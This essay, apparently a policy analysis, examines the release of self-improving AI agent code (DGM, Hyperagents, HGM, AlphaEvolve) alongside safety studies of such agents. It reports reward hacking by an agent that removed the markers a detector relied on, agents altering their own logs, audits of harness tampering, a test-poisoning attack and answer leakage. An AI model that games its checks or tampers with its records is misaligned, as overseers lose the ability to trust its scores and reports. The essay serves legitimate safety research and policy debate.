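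The team ran another search to test whether the DGM could fix this behavior. The search lasted 150 rounds and scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three SWE-bench tasks, with credit for avoiding fake tool calls and for making real ones. Whenever an agent actually used a tool, its code put special markers in the log. A model that imitated a tool call would copy the markers into its own text, where a detector could find them. The team told the agents not to change the markers and hid the detector's code from them.

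Agent 96 scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls and tried ways to deal with fake ones, such as removing them from the text. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, because it had stopped writing the markers that the detector looked for. The fake tool calls continued. This is reward hacking, and it produced the highest score in the archive. Someone who downloaded the archive and chose an agent by score alone would have picked Agent 114.

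The paper prints the edit in full. The edit removes the lines that write the markers and stores the same information in a different format, under a comment about using "structured format instead of text markers". It looks like routine tidying. It shows that the agent broke an explicit instruction and that the detector would fail as a result, but not whether the model was trying to raise its score or just reorganizing its log.

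The case also affects how far outsiders can trust the published records. The outer program, which the agents can't modify, stores the lineage of edits. But an agent's own code writes much of the log of its work, and agent 114 changed that code. A self-improving agent can therefore corrupt its own log, on purpose or by accident, but the edit that did so remains visible in the lineage.

Sakana AI says this lineage let the team catch the problem quickly. That is fair, although the case was easy because the archive was small and a perfect score appeared suspiciously early. Outsiders can also use the released logs to repeat the team's search for stored test answers in the main runs, which is the more important check on the results. The logs are less helpful for estimating how often agents hack their rewards. The team reports that reward hacking happened more often when agents could see the detector's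 code, but it gives no rates.

### Hyperagents and the editable improver

In the DGM, o1 diagnosed agents using a prompt that people had written and agents could not change. The prompt is about GitHub issues and software tests, so it is of little use outside programming. The DGM also relies on editing an agent being a coding task. An agent that gets better at judging research papers would not necessarily get better at rewriting itself.

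*Hyperagents*, which first appeared in March 2026, addresses both problems. Jenny Zhang, a joint first author of the DGM paper, led the work during an internship at Meta, with colleagues from Meta and several universities. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including its own code. The meta agent starts out very simple. It gets a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code, along with the location of earlier results and the number of rounds left.

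| Component | DGM | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's prompts, tools and workflow | Editable | Editable |
| The procedure that decides what to improve | Fixed | Editable |
| The choice of parents from the archive | Fixed | Fixed, except in one side experiment |
| The tasks and the scoring | Fixed | Fixed |
| The base model | Fixed | Fixed |

Zhang and colleagues prevented agents from changing the scoring, partly to stop them from gaming it. In a side experiment, they let the system rewrite the rule for choosing parent agents, starting from random selection. The system produced several textbook methods, but its rules did no better than the one written by people.

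On coding, the new system did about as well as the old one, raising its score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7% without any prompt designed for programming. It also learned to predict whether machine learning conferences had accepted a paper, and was right for 71% of 100 unseen papers, compared with 63% for the automated reviewer from the second version of the AI Scientist. In a third domain, it wrote the reward functions used to train a simulated four-legged robot, and scored slightly higher than a standard hand-written one (0.372 against 0.348). The original DGM had a median score of zero in both new domains, but when people rewrote its diagnosis prompt for each one, it scored 59% on the papers and 0.348 on the robot. The remaining gap to Hyperagents was not statistically significant, so the new design mainly saved people the work of adapting the system.

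Its most interesting result concerns recursion, or whether an evolved agent is a better improver than its ancestor when both start from the same point. Few studies have tested this, and Zhang and colleagues ran a close version of the test. They froze meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, then had them improve an agent that grades answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the original meta agent had a median gain of zero, while the evolved meta agents, starting from the same task agent, gained 62 percentage points. Transferring only the evolved task agent produced a gain of 10 points. This is good evidence that the system had become better at making improvements and that the ability carried over to a new subject.

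The gap is smaller than it looks, though. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so much of the gain may have come from correcting the format. In a longer comparison, both versions could keep modifying themselves for 200 rounds. The one with evolved agents reached 64% and the one that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that was not significant. The earlier experience gave the system a head start but did not clearly raise its final score. Progress also levelled off within a few hundred rounds, so the team does not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

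The evolved meta agents had developed useful habits, such as tracking scores across generations and keeping notes in a memory file that nobody had asked for. They noted that generation 55 judged papers fairly accurately but too harshly, and that generation 66 was too lenient and accepted 94% of them. The next edit added explicit grounds for rejection. Outsiders can read the memory file because the team released its logs, prompts and evolved agents.

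This generality matters for dual use because it lowers the skill a user needs. Someone who wanted to use the DGM for a harmful task outside coding would first have to rewrite its diagnosis prompt. With Hyperagents, a scored set of tasks may be enough. An expert would save little effort, since such a prompt is not hard to write.

The team again ran its experiments in containers, this time without general internet access and with limits on time, memory and computing power. It acknowledged that such safeguards may come under strain or even become infeasible as these systems grow more capable. Yet the code's README carries a warning nearly identical to the DGM's and again asks users to accept the risks.

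### What the non-commercial licence does

Meta published the Hyperagents code under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, modify and share it for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source. Uses intended mainly for commercial advantage or payment, such as building the code into a paid coding assistant, require separate permission. This restriction makes the code source-available rather than open source, although the paper calls the repository open-sourced.

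The licence would make a poor safety measure. Criminals can ignore it, and it allows a hobbyist to delete the sandbox and connect the loop to the open internet but doesn't allow a start-up to sell a carefully tested bug finder. Copyright also protects only the code, not the method. The paper sets out the algorithm in less than a page, so a company with a few good engineers could write its own version.

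Zhang and colleagues do not present the licence as a safety measure. Their main safety discussion covers sandboxing, logging, human oversight and trust, and doesn't mention it. Meta has released a lot of other research code on similar terms, so the licence seems more likely to reflect company habit or a wish to keep the code from competitors than worry about misuse. The restriction may even hinder safety work, because university researchers can use the code freely but a safety team at an AI company would have to ask its lawyers whether its research counts as commercial.

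### The Huxley-Gödel Machine and other reuse

The clearest case of reuse is the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which a team at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia posted in October 2025, five months after the DGM's release. The team included Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had described the original Gödel machine in 2003. They based their code on the DGM repository, kept the DGM's starting agent for their comparisons, and thanked Zhang and Hu for sharing their experience of building the DGM.

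Wang and colleagues doubted the DGM's assumption that agents with high scores are the best to modify. The HGM instead rates each agent by the share of tests passed by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its descendants pass 6 of 40, while agent B passes 8 of 20 and its descendants pass 28 of 40. A has the higher individual score, but its clade has passed only 30% of its tests and B's has passed 60%, so the HGM would favour B as the next parent.

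The HGM also tests agents more selectively than the DGM, which runs each working child through a large batch of tasks even if it keeps failing. The HGM chooses one agent and one task at a time, favouring agents that have done well so far. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests run, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents in the archive. Under that rule, 800 tests allow about 55 agents.

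To test the DGM's assumption, the team measured how well each system's rating of an agent predicted the best score among that agent's descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.29 for the DGM's rating and 0.78 for the HGM's. These figures give more weight to ratings based on more tests. Without the weighting, the gap is much smaller on SWE-bench (0.41 against 0.51) but large on Polyglot (0.36 against 0.87). An agent's own score predicts its descendants' performance to some extent, but less well than the DGM's design assumes.

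The team then ran both systems with the same models, the same starting agent and 800 tests each.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot subset | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The HGM's lead in accuracy is about two tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be luck. The reduction in computing time is more convincing, but some of it comes from better scheduling of parallel work. Since both systems ran the same number of tests, the cost of model calls may not have fallen nearly as much.

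In a larger run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the HGM raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. The team describes the result as human-level agent design. On a related set of 300 tasks, the evolved agent did only slightly better than SWE-agent, a leading scaffold designed by people, solving 49.0% compared with 47.6% using the same model. When the team excluded tasks that the search had already used, the scores were 40.1% and 39.6%, a difference of about one task.

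Two other features of this work matter more for judging the DGM's release. First, it also served as an outside replication. Within five months, another team had run the DGM's loop with other models, and it still improved the starting agent, though by less than in the original paper. Second, the loop produced better agents in Polyglot runs that used only Qwen3-Coder models, which are open-weight, so no company can withdraw them. The original DGM experiments had depended on OpenAI and Anthropic, which could in principle have cut off a customer.

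*Huxley-Gödel Machine* reuses the DGM's code, and its README repeats the DGM's four-sentence warning word for word, including the reassurance about "the models we use", although the models were now different. Wang and colleagues ran their own experiments in a sandbox and wrote that an agent able to rewrite itself carries inherent risk. But a reader can't tell from the README whether anyone reconsidered the level of risk or simply kept the old text.

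Other reuse is harder to trace. Ren and colleagues place the DGM and the HGM in the same line of work as Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while solving a task, but this doesn't mean that they share code. *Mendel Gödel Machine*, another paper on self-improving coding agents, followed in August 2026. Terry Lee, a self-taught developer in Georgia with no team or institution, has made the DGM and Hyperagents parts of a personal collection of connected agents. The DGM repository also has more than 2,000 stars on GitHub. Neither fact shows that anyone outside research has obtained a much more capable agent from the code.

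### Faster science and faster spread

The release sped up research. Within half a year, a second team had rerun the DGM, found a weakness in how it chooses parents, and cut the computing time by more than half. The team could attribute the difference to its new search method because both systems started from the same agent and used the same test code. If it had rebuilt the DGM from the paper, a poor result could have meant that the method was weak or that the copy was faulty. *Hyperagents* also reused the design, but Zhang already had the code, so that project is weaker evidence for the value of publishing it.

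The same events also spread the capability. The HGM made the search faster and moved it to open-weight models, and its team published that code too. Here the scientific advance and the diffusion are largely the same thing, because a more efficient search is also cheaper to run for everyone who downloads it, including people with bad intentions.

It is less clear how much the DGM's release added to what was already available. Another group described a similar system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, at about the same time, and Wang and colleagues tested that one too. The basic loop is simple enough for a competent team to write from a description. Withholding the DGM code would probably have delayed the spread of the technique by months at most, and nothing known about the code's later use suggests that the delay would have prevented any harm.

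Releasing the code only on request would have been a serious alternative. The HGM team were academics already in touch with the DGM's developers, so they would very likely have received the code, and most of the documented scientific benefit would have survived. Lee and other independent developers might not have received it. That would have limited the code's spread with little harm to the published research, but only until another team released its own version without restrictions. Outsiders would also have lost access to the logs, though the team could have published those separately. For a system as weak as the 2025 DGM, the small reduction in risk probably didn't justify vetting every applicant. The case for vetting is stronger for a general improver like Hyperagents running on much stronger models, even with a warning in the README.

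## The misevolution study: safety research on released agents

Supporters of open release say that safety researchers need working agents to study. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested that claim in practice by checking whether seven existing systems became less safe as they improved themselves. The team worked mainly at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and ICLR accepted the paper for 2026. The researchers also had to decide what to do with their own code and data, which they called dual-use.

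### How an agent misevolves

Misevolution is the team's word for self-improvement that goes off course and leads to an undesirable or harmful result. It can happen without anyone attacking the agent or feeding it bad examples. For example, a customer service agent might keep a record of its conversations and the ratings it received. If it learns from these records that refunds earn high ratings, it might start offering refunds to people who never asked for one, which is an improvement by its own measure.

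Shao and colleagues studied four ways an agent can change itself: retraining its base model, accumulating memories, writing or downloading tools, and rearranging its workflow, the sequence of model calls that leads to an answer. The study covers much more than agents that rewrite their own scaffold. The team did not run the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the closest system they ran was AFlow, which represents a workflow as code and rewrites that code to search for a better one.

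| Route | System | How it improves | What the team worked with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Absolute-Zero | Trains on coding tasks it sets itself | Weights before and after, official training method |
| Model | AgentGen | Trains on planning tasks in generated environments | Weights before and after |
| Model | SEAgent | Trains on computer tasks of rising difficulty | Weights before and after |
| Memory | SE-Agent | Distils strategies from earlier bug fixes | The agent, running on an open-weight model |
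| Memory | AgentNet | Retrieves records of past successes and failures | Its prompt template and memory mechanism |
| Tools | Alita | Writes tools and reuses them | Its design principles, which the team followed in a simulation |
| Workflow | AFlow | Searches for better arrangements of model calls | Official method and data |

SEAgent and SE-Agent are different systems. Shao and colleagues thanked the developers of the three self-trained systems for publishing the model weights.

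### Safety before and after

Every model the team tested was less safe after training itself. The team repeated Absolute-Zero's training for 200 steps, testing the model every ten steps on a standard set of 400 harmful requests, and found that its safety declined gradually. Before its self-training, SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites. Afterwards, in the team's examples, it followed the instructions and clicked on the sites.

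Self-improvement itself may not have caused the decline in safety. Pu and colleagues note in their survey that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety, so hand-picked training data might have caused a similar decline. The result still matters to anyone who plans to let a model train itself, because the damage came from data with nothing visibly dangerous in it. A round of extra safety training repaired little of the damage, raising one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%.

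The first memory experiment involved no training. SE-Agent, running on the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on 50 ordinary bug-fixing tasks for three rounds and distilled strategies from them. The team then asked the model for 160 pieces of malicious code, with and without those strategies in the prompt. Adding the strategies lowered the refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the number of successful attacks from 1 to 33.

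Part of that drop may come from the prompt, which also told the model at some length to learn from earlier successes in completing its task. A long block of unrelated text might also have weakened refusals. When the team told the model to treat its memories only as reference material, refusals recovered to 66.9%.

The other memory experiment was more artificial, because the team wrote the memories by hand. They wrote six for each of 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and arranged them so that the action with the best record could be bad for the customer or the business. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the bad action in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the memories. So the models rely too much on a misleading record, but the experiment didn't measure how often an agent would build up such a record by itself. In one example, a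 100-round simulation, the agent behaved well until about round 60, when its safety collapsed shortly after it had received a high rating for an unreasonable refund.

To test tool reuse, the team gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and might lead the agent to write a tool. The second was similar, but carelessly reusing that tool could be dangerous. Eight models behaved unsafely in 56% to 76% of cases, averaging 65.5%. The paper's introduction reports "over 76%", but that was the worst model's rate. These rates do not prove that reuse is the problem, since a model writing new code for the second task might leave the same flaws.

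Agents were even worse at vetting other people's code. The team hid malicious code in popular GitHub projects, producing 371 samples. The best of six models refused to turn these into tools only 7.28% of the time. Telling the agents to check for safety beforehand raised this rate to 69%, which means much of the failure came from not having been told to check.

AFlow improved a workflow for ordinary programming problems over 20 rounds. The winning workflow generated three answers and used another model call to choose one. The refusal rate on malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues traced the drop to the last step, which favoured detailed answers and therefore favoured working malware over less detailed, harmless mock-ups.

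A rough calculation supports them. If each of three answers had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the last step always chose code over a refusal, about 4.8% of requests would end in a refusal. Answers to the same request aren't independent, so the close match is partly luck. But the workflow could have become much less safe even if the model was just as likely to refuse each time.

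### Which findings depended on open systems

The training curve for Absolute-Zero is the clearest case. To produce it, the team needed a base model it could retrain and a training method it could run, and no paper or hosted service would have supplied both. A company could in principle have let outsiders query its models before and after self-training, which would have been enough to find a drop. But it would have had to keep the old version online and tolerate harmful requests in the tens of thousands, since one of the test sets contains more than 21,000.

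The SE-Agent and AFlow results required access to the systems' internals. The team had to add the memories to an otherwise unchanged model and read the three draft answers as well as the final one. It could also test fixes. Telling AFlow's last step to pay attention to safety reduced successful attacks only from 83.1% to 77.5%, but a user of a hosted product could not have run that test. A good programmer might have rebuilt either system from its paper, though the results would have been less certain.

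A detailed paper and some ordinary API accounts would have been enough for the other three experiments. The team simulated Alita's tool-building from its published design, and mostly tested models that companies offer as a hosted service. The experiment with hidden malicious code didn't involve a complete self-improving agent, and the one with handwritten memories needed little more than a prompt template.

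So the study supports the claim that openness helps safety research, but it supports open weights at least as much as open agent code. It is also the kind of safety work that developers often leave undone. *Mendel Gödel Machine*, for instance, acknowledges that its evolved agents received no dedicated safety audits.

### Later studies of the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents

Two studies from 2026 bear more directly on agents that rewrite their scaffolds. The DGM's developers had reported reward hacking without saying how often it happened. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) tried to estimate such rates from the published run records of five systems. They count an edit as tampering if it makes results, records or permissions untrustworthy, whatever the reason for the edit. One example is a line of code that replaces the measured accuracy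 with a perfect score before saving the result.

The misevolution study first planted tampering edits and harmless look-alikes in real code changes to find out which language models could tell them apart. It then used one of the better and cheaper auditors, GPT 5.6 Luna, to check the real records. The model flagged at least one problem in 63.1% of the DGM's iterations, 73.6% of Hyperagents' and 18.3% of AFlow's.

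I would not read these as rates of cheating.

The auditor caught about 75% of the planted tampering but also flagged 6.3% of the harmless look-alikes. At that rate, an honest change with ten edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. The look-alikes were meant to be confusing, so ordinary edits should cause fewer false alarms, but the true share of tampering could still be well below 63.1%. The category also includes incomplete or wrongly attributed records, so the audit doesn't contradict the DGM team, which had looked for stored test answers and found none.

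In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) chose to study the DGM, Hyperagents and the Self-Improving Coding Agent partly because their code is public. They examined whether someone who controls only the test tasks could corrupt an agent that improves itself on them. The attack worked on Hyperagents and the Self-Improving Coding Agent. Later versions of both agents wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, and often continued to do so after further rounds on clean tests.

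The attack failed against the original DGM, whose diagnosis prompt calls for general improvements and discourages task-specific ones. It succeeded only after the researchers rewrote that prompt. This finding is useful to anyone designing such an agent, and the researchers could make it only because they were able to change the code.

The researchers also found a bug in both the DGM and Hyperagents. The containers for Polyglot-style tests held the answers in the project's version history, and a newer base model sometimes looked them up. The Hyperagents developers confirmed the problem and the proposed fix. The older models in the original coding experiments may never have exploited the leak, but anyone who reran the code with a current model could have reported inflated scores. Attackers can also read this research, including its account of what makes an attack work.

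### Access on request

Developers could have given these researchers access without publishing the code to everyone, but it is hard to decide who counts as a researcher. Affiliation is easy to check but a poor guide. The misevolution study's two lead authors were interns when they did the work, and both that team and the tampering auditors worked mainly at Chinese institutions, which an American company might have turned down for reasons unrelated to the research. It would make more sense to judge the project by asking for a research question, a plan for containing the agent and the name of someone responsible.

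The developers know their system best, but if they reviewed researchers' applications, they would be choosing their own critics. They would have reason to reject a team that hoped to find tampering in most of an agent's iterations. A university committee or a government AI institute could decide instead, with a deadline and no power to block publication, but it would need funding.

Case-by-case approval would most hinder studies that compare several systems. Shao and colleagues used seven, from different developers. If each developer independently approved 80% of requests, the chance of getting all seven would be about 21%. Reviewing applications would also burden developers. A hundred a year at two hours each would take five working weeks, and in an academic group, the student who understood the code may already have graduated.

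Developers can give researchers partial access to an agent. The tampering audit needed only run records, which a developer could publish while restricting the runnable code. Roesner and Kohno had to edit prompts and swap base models, but they could have done this on a server that the developer controlled. No copy would have left the developer's control, but the developer would have had to provide the computing power and could have watched its critics work.

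### What the misevolution team promised and published

In their ethics statement, Shao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could reuse their methods and data, and single out the dataset of malicious code. They promise a "gated release strategy" for any future open-source release, but the commitments they list do not include an application process. The main one is a modified MIT licence: the team would add an ethical-use clause to this short and very permissive open-source licence. The team also promises to watch for misuse and reserves the right to withdraw the code.

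The clause describes the software as intended for academic research only and forbids users from applying its "methods, tools, or ideas" to harmful, malicious or unlawful activities. It puts all responsibility for misuse on the user. Since copyright covers only the code, the ban on using the methods and ideas is closer to a request than a licence condition. The restriction to academic research also leaves it somewhat unclear whether a company's safety team may use the code, as does Hyperagents' non-commercial licence.

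The release seems to differ from what was promised. An early abstract of *Your Agent May Misevolve* gives a GitHub address for the code and data. By May 2026, the project's GitHub page offered commands for rerunning several of the experiments but mentioned neither an application process nor a licence. The files could still include a licence, so it is unclear whether the team ever attached the promised clause. If it did not, malicious users would hardly be affected, but honest researchers would be worse off than under the promised terms, because copyright law gives them no general permission to reuse unlicensed code.

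The page also has no instructions for the experiment with hidden malicious code, or for the SE-Agent and AFlow experiments. The getting-started section reads "Coming soon", so the instructions may be unfinished rather than withheld for safety. But publishing the evaluation scripts without the malicious samples would have been a sensible policy, and more effective than the clause.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

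Other licences also restrict use, as the ethical-use clause does. The RAIL initiative says in *From RAIL to Open RAIL* that it was founded in 2019 and that its first Responsible AI Licenses covered source code and end-user software. People may use the work only if they obey the restrictions. Under the OpenRAIL version, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, anyone who distributes a modified copy must also pass on the restrictions.

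Licences that restrict how a model can be used are fairly common. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, looked at 1.7 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of the roughly 650,000 that had a licence, 12.1% had one with use restrictions and 61.5% had an ordinary open-source one. The team also ran a website that generates custom licences. People made 308 of them in 14 months, and nearly half covered source code.

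The website's standard clauses are poorly suited to self-improving agents. Every licence it generates forbids uses such as weaponry and unaccredited medical advice, but the ban on malware is optional, and only 19% of the licences included it. None of the website's 25 clauses covers running self-modifying code outside a sandbox.

To enforce the licence, the copyright holder has to discover the breach, identify the user and go to court. Third parties harmed by the software generally can't enforce a licence they didn't grant. McDuff and colleagues, who favour these licences, concede that tools for tracking adherence are "severely lacking". Existing scanners may detect licensed code in a program but not what someone is doing with it. The team suggests watermarks and model fingerprints, which help to trace models and their outputs, but a scaffold running on a private computer may leave no such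 trace.

The law is also unsettled. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) note that people regularly violate such terms and argue that courts have good reasons not to enforce many of them, including that enforcement can discourage good-faith research. They would rather have legislators decide which uses to ban. Their article concerns models and outputs, and a scaffold written by people has a stronger claim to copyright. But American copyright law requires a human author, so the licence may not cover edits that an evolved agent wrote itself.

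Free-software advocates object on principle to any list of forbidden purposes. In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation called "Responsible AI" licences nonfree and unethical, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses are Unethical and Nonfree*. Vague wording is a more practical problem. *Good and not Evil* (2019) quotes an earlier modified MIT licence for JSON-related software, which adds only that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil". That is too vague for a cautious company lawyer to work with, and criminals can ignore it.

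Defenders reply that the licences were never aimed mainly at criminals. Companies have lawyers, and they have reputations and money to lose, so even a small risk of a lawsuit may deter them from a use the licence explicitly forbids. The licences are also meant to change what developers consider normal. The Open Source Initiative's webinar summary, *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, describes their original aim as self-regulation and establishing norms. McDuff and colleagues found similar restrictions, some almost identically worded, in licences from different organisations, which suggests that some common expectations have formed.

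Those expectations are not very stable, though. DeepSeek released its V3 model with use restrictions and its later R1 model under a plain MIT licence. A clause that names the forbidden uses and explicitly permits security research is probably still worth having, because it is easy to add and gives a developer grounds to act against a company that breaks it. But it would not be a good reason to release something dangerous.

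## AlphaEvolve and autoresearch: withheld code and a loop anyone can copy

Licences only govern code that people already have. Developers can also withhold their code and publish a description of it, as Google DeepMind did in May 2025 with AlphaEvolve. This system improves computer programs by repeatedly editing and testing them. Six days later an outside developer released an imitation. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, whose loop is so simple that a competent programmer could rebuild it from a short paragraph. Both cases raise doubts about how much withholding the code for such a loop would delay others.

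### How AlphaEvolve works

A user gives AlphaEvolve a starting program and an evaluator, a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. Comments in the starting program mark the parts the system may change. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) give the loop as six lines of pseudo-code in *AlphaEvolve*, the project's white paper. The system picks a parent program from its database, adds a few other programs as inspiration, and puts them all into a prompt with their scores. A base model replies with edits, each consisting of a piece of existing code and its replacement. The system applies the edits, runs the evaluator on the new program and stores the result in the database.

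AlphaEvolve generates most of its ideas with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast, and occasional better ones with the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro. A full evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing time, so the user can set easy tests that a candidate must pass before the system runs harder ones.

AlphaEvolve edits the program it is given but not its own scaffold, so it is not a self-improving agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). It can still benefit indirectly from its own work, because Google has used it to speed up the training of Gemini, the model it runs on.

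### What Google gained from it

The most valuable result may be a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the scheduler favours the machine with the highest score. A machine where the job would take half of both gets −3. If the machine had much more free processor capacity, so that c was 0.1 and m was still 0.5, it would get −5.8. The rule therefore tends to avoid filling a machine's memory while its processors sit idle, which would leave capacity that no other job could use. Google found that it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average.

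AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on an AI chip. The kernel ran 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so speeding it up could not have saved more than that. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that the feedback loop, in which a better AlphaEvolve improves Gemini and a better Gemini improves AlphaEvolve, takes months.

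The other two engineering results were a 32% speed-up of a different kernel and a simpler circuit for Google's AI chips, although the company's later design tools independently found the same simplification. The team also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires.

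### What the company published and withheld

The white paper discloses a fair amount besides the loop: an example prompt and reply, tests of the system with parts removed, and the complete set of edits behind the 48-multiplication result. The team also posted its mathematical constructions with code for checking them, so readers could verify those results without running AlphaEvolve.

Google did not release AlphaEvolve's code or the evaluators used for the engineering results, including a simulator of its data centres built on records of past workloads. Outsiders therefore cannot check the 0.7% figure themselves. The paper includes the scheduling rule but not the rule that sped up Gemini's training.

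Neither Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), nor the white paper gives a reason for withholding the code. The company later sold access to the system, which makes a commercial motive plausible, but calling the decision a safety measure or purely commercial would be a guess.

Access has since widened, but the code remains private. The announcement promised an early access programme for selected academics. Google Cloud opened a private preview to businesses in December 2025 and made the system available to all its customers on 9 July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). The payments company Klarna tried nearly 6,000 candidate programs over three weeks and reported doubling the speed of one of its largest machine learning pipelines.

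Customers request candidate programs from Google, score them on their own machines and send back the scores. Google can therefore refuse a customer and see the code its system generates, which is an advantage over a public release. But the customer keeps the evaluator, so Google may not know what the scores measure. For example, a request to make a network scanner faster could come from a security firm or a criminal.

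### OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025. On 20 May, Asankhaya Sharma, the technology chief of a small software company, introduced OpenEvolve in a community article on Hugging Face, *OpenEvolve* (2025). In a later talk, also called *OpenEvolve*, Sharma (2025) said the team had read the AlphaEvolve paper and decided to replicate the work as open-source software. OpenEvolve has the same four components as AlphaEvolve, with almost the same names, and marks editable code with identical comments.

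Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve, which Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) describe in *ShinkaEvolve*, about four months after AlphaEvolve was announced. It borrows AlphaEvolve's comment markers and edit format, and adapts one of its rules for choosing parents from the DGM. The team added its own methods for wasting fewer attempts. The system compares each proposed program with earlier ones and, if they are nearly identical, has a model judge whether the new one is different enough to test. It also tracks which base models have produced the biggest improvements and calls those more often.

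Sakana AI released the code for *ShinkaEvolve* under the Apache 2.0 licence. In its announcement, the company objected that existing systems were closed and needed thousands of attempts, and said it hoped an open one would speed up discovery in many fields. The paper's paragraph on ethics covers the benefits of wider access and the concern that model fees could limit it. It doesn't cover misuse, even though one of the paper's four demonstrations is a better way to train language models. There, 30 rounds of search on a small model produced a new formula for spreading work among the specialized parts of a network, and the formula also helped a model with about five times as many parameters.

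### Packing 26 circles in a square

All three systems have been used to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The AlphaEvolve score below is the more precise figure that Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2026) give in a prize entry for *ShinkaEvolve*.

| System | Date | Base models | Attempts | Sum of radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | before May 2025 | none | | 2.634 |
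| AlphaEvolve | May 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | not reported for this problem | 2.63586 |
| OpenEvolve | May 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | more than 100 generations | 2.634 |
| ShinkaEvolve | September 2025 | a changing mix | about 150 | 2.63598 |

Sharma described OpenEvolve's result as matching AlphaEvolve's to within 0.04%. That is true but flattering, because AlphaEvolve had improved on the earlier record by only 0.07%. To the precision reported, OpenEvolve's result just equaled that earlier record.

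It also needed human help. The score rose from about 1.87 to 2.32 by generation 100, with circles arranged in a grid. Sharma then changed several settings and rewrote the prompt to suggest optimization techniques. After that, the system wrote a program that used SLSQP, a standard optimization routine that anyone can download, and the score rose to 2.634.

ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve by very little. If the square were a metre wide, the two sums would differ by about an eighth of a millimetre. The saving in attempts is more impressive, but its size is uncertain. Lange and colleagues compare their 150 attempts with the thousands that earlier systems needed, but the AlphaEvolve white paper reports only that thousands are enough in general and gives no count for the circles.

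A single geometry problem is a weak test of whether outsiders have reproduced a whole system, because the evaluator takes only a few lines of code and runs in seconds, and the copiers knew the score they had to beat. The copies do less well in broader comparisons but still come close to AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (October 2025) introduced another open system, which equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. Its developers also reported that open-weight models gave good results for their cost.

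ShinkaEvolve has also proved useful outside geometry. In a 2025 international programming contest, the winning team used it to speed up the central part of its solver. On large problems, the running time fell from 127 seconds to 13. According to Sakana AI, the search took 320 trials and cost around $60.

### What the copies did not reproduce

The base models were easy to obtain. Sharma could rent Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the two models in AlphaEvolve, from Google. The tools and data Google had built around the loop were much harder to get. An outsider with OpenEvolve had no simulator of Google's data centres and no collection of the matrix sizes that Gemini's engineers use. Few outsiders could devote 100 hours of computing to each candidate. Neither OpenEvolve's launch article nor the ShinkaEvolve paper reports an attempt at the 48-multiplication result.

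The copies also came without the experience needed to use them well. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that expert users spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that steered it towards valid solutions. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano similarly helped Google with its mathematical results, suggesting most of the successful problems and advising on how to set them up. Publishing the code would have passed on little of this knowledge, so withholding the code did little to protect it.

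### Autoresearch: the loop in one file

Karpathy's autoresearch applies the same idea to training a language model. According to his announcement, which Garry's List reproduces, the training code is a single file of about 630 lines that runs on one GPU, the type of chip used for most AI work. The code is a cut-down version of nanochat, his earlier teaching project on building a small chatbot. A person writes instructions in a text file, and a coding agent then edits the training code, including the network's design and settings such as how fast it learns.

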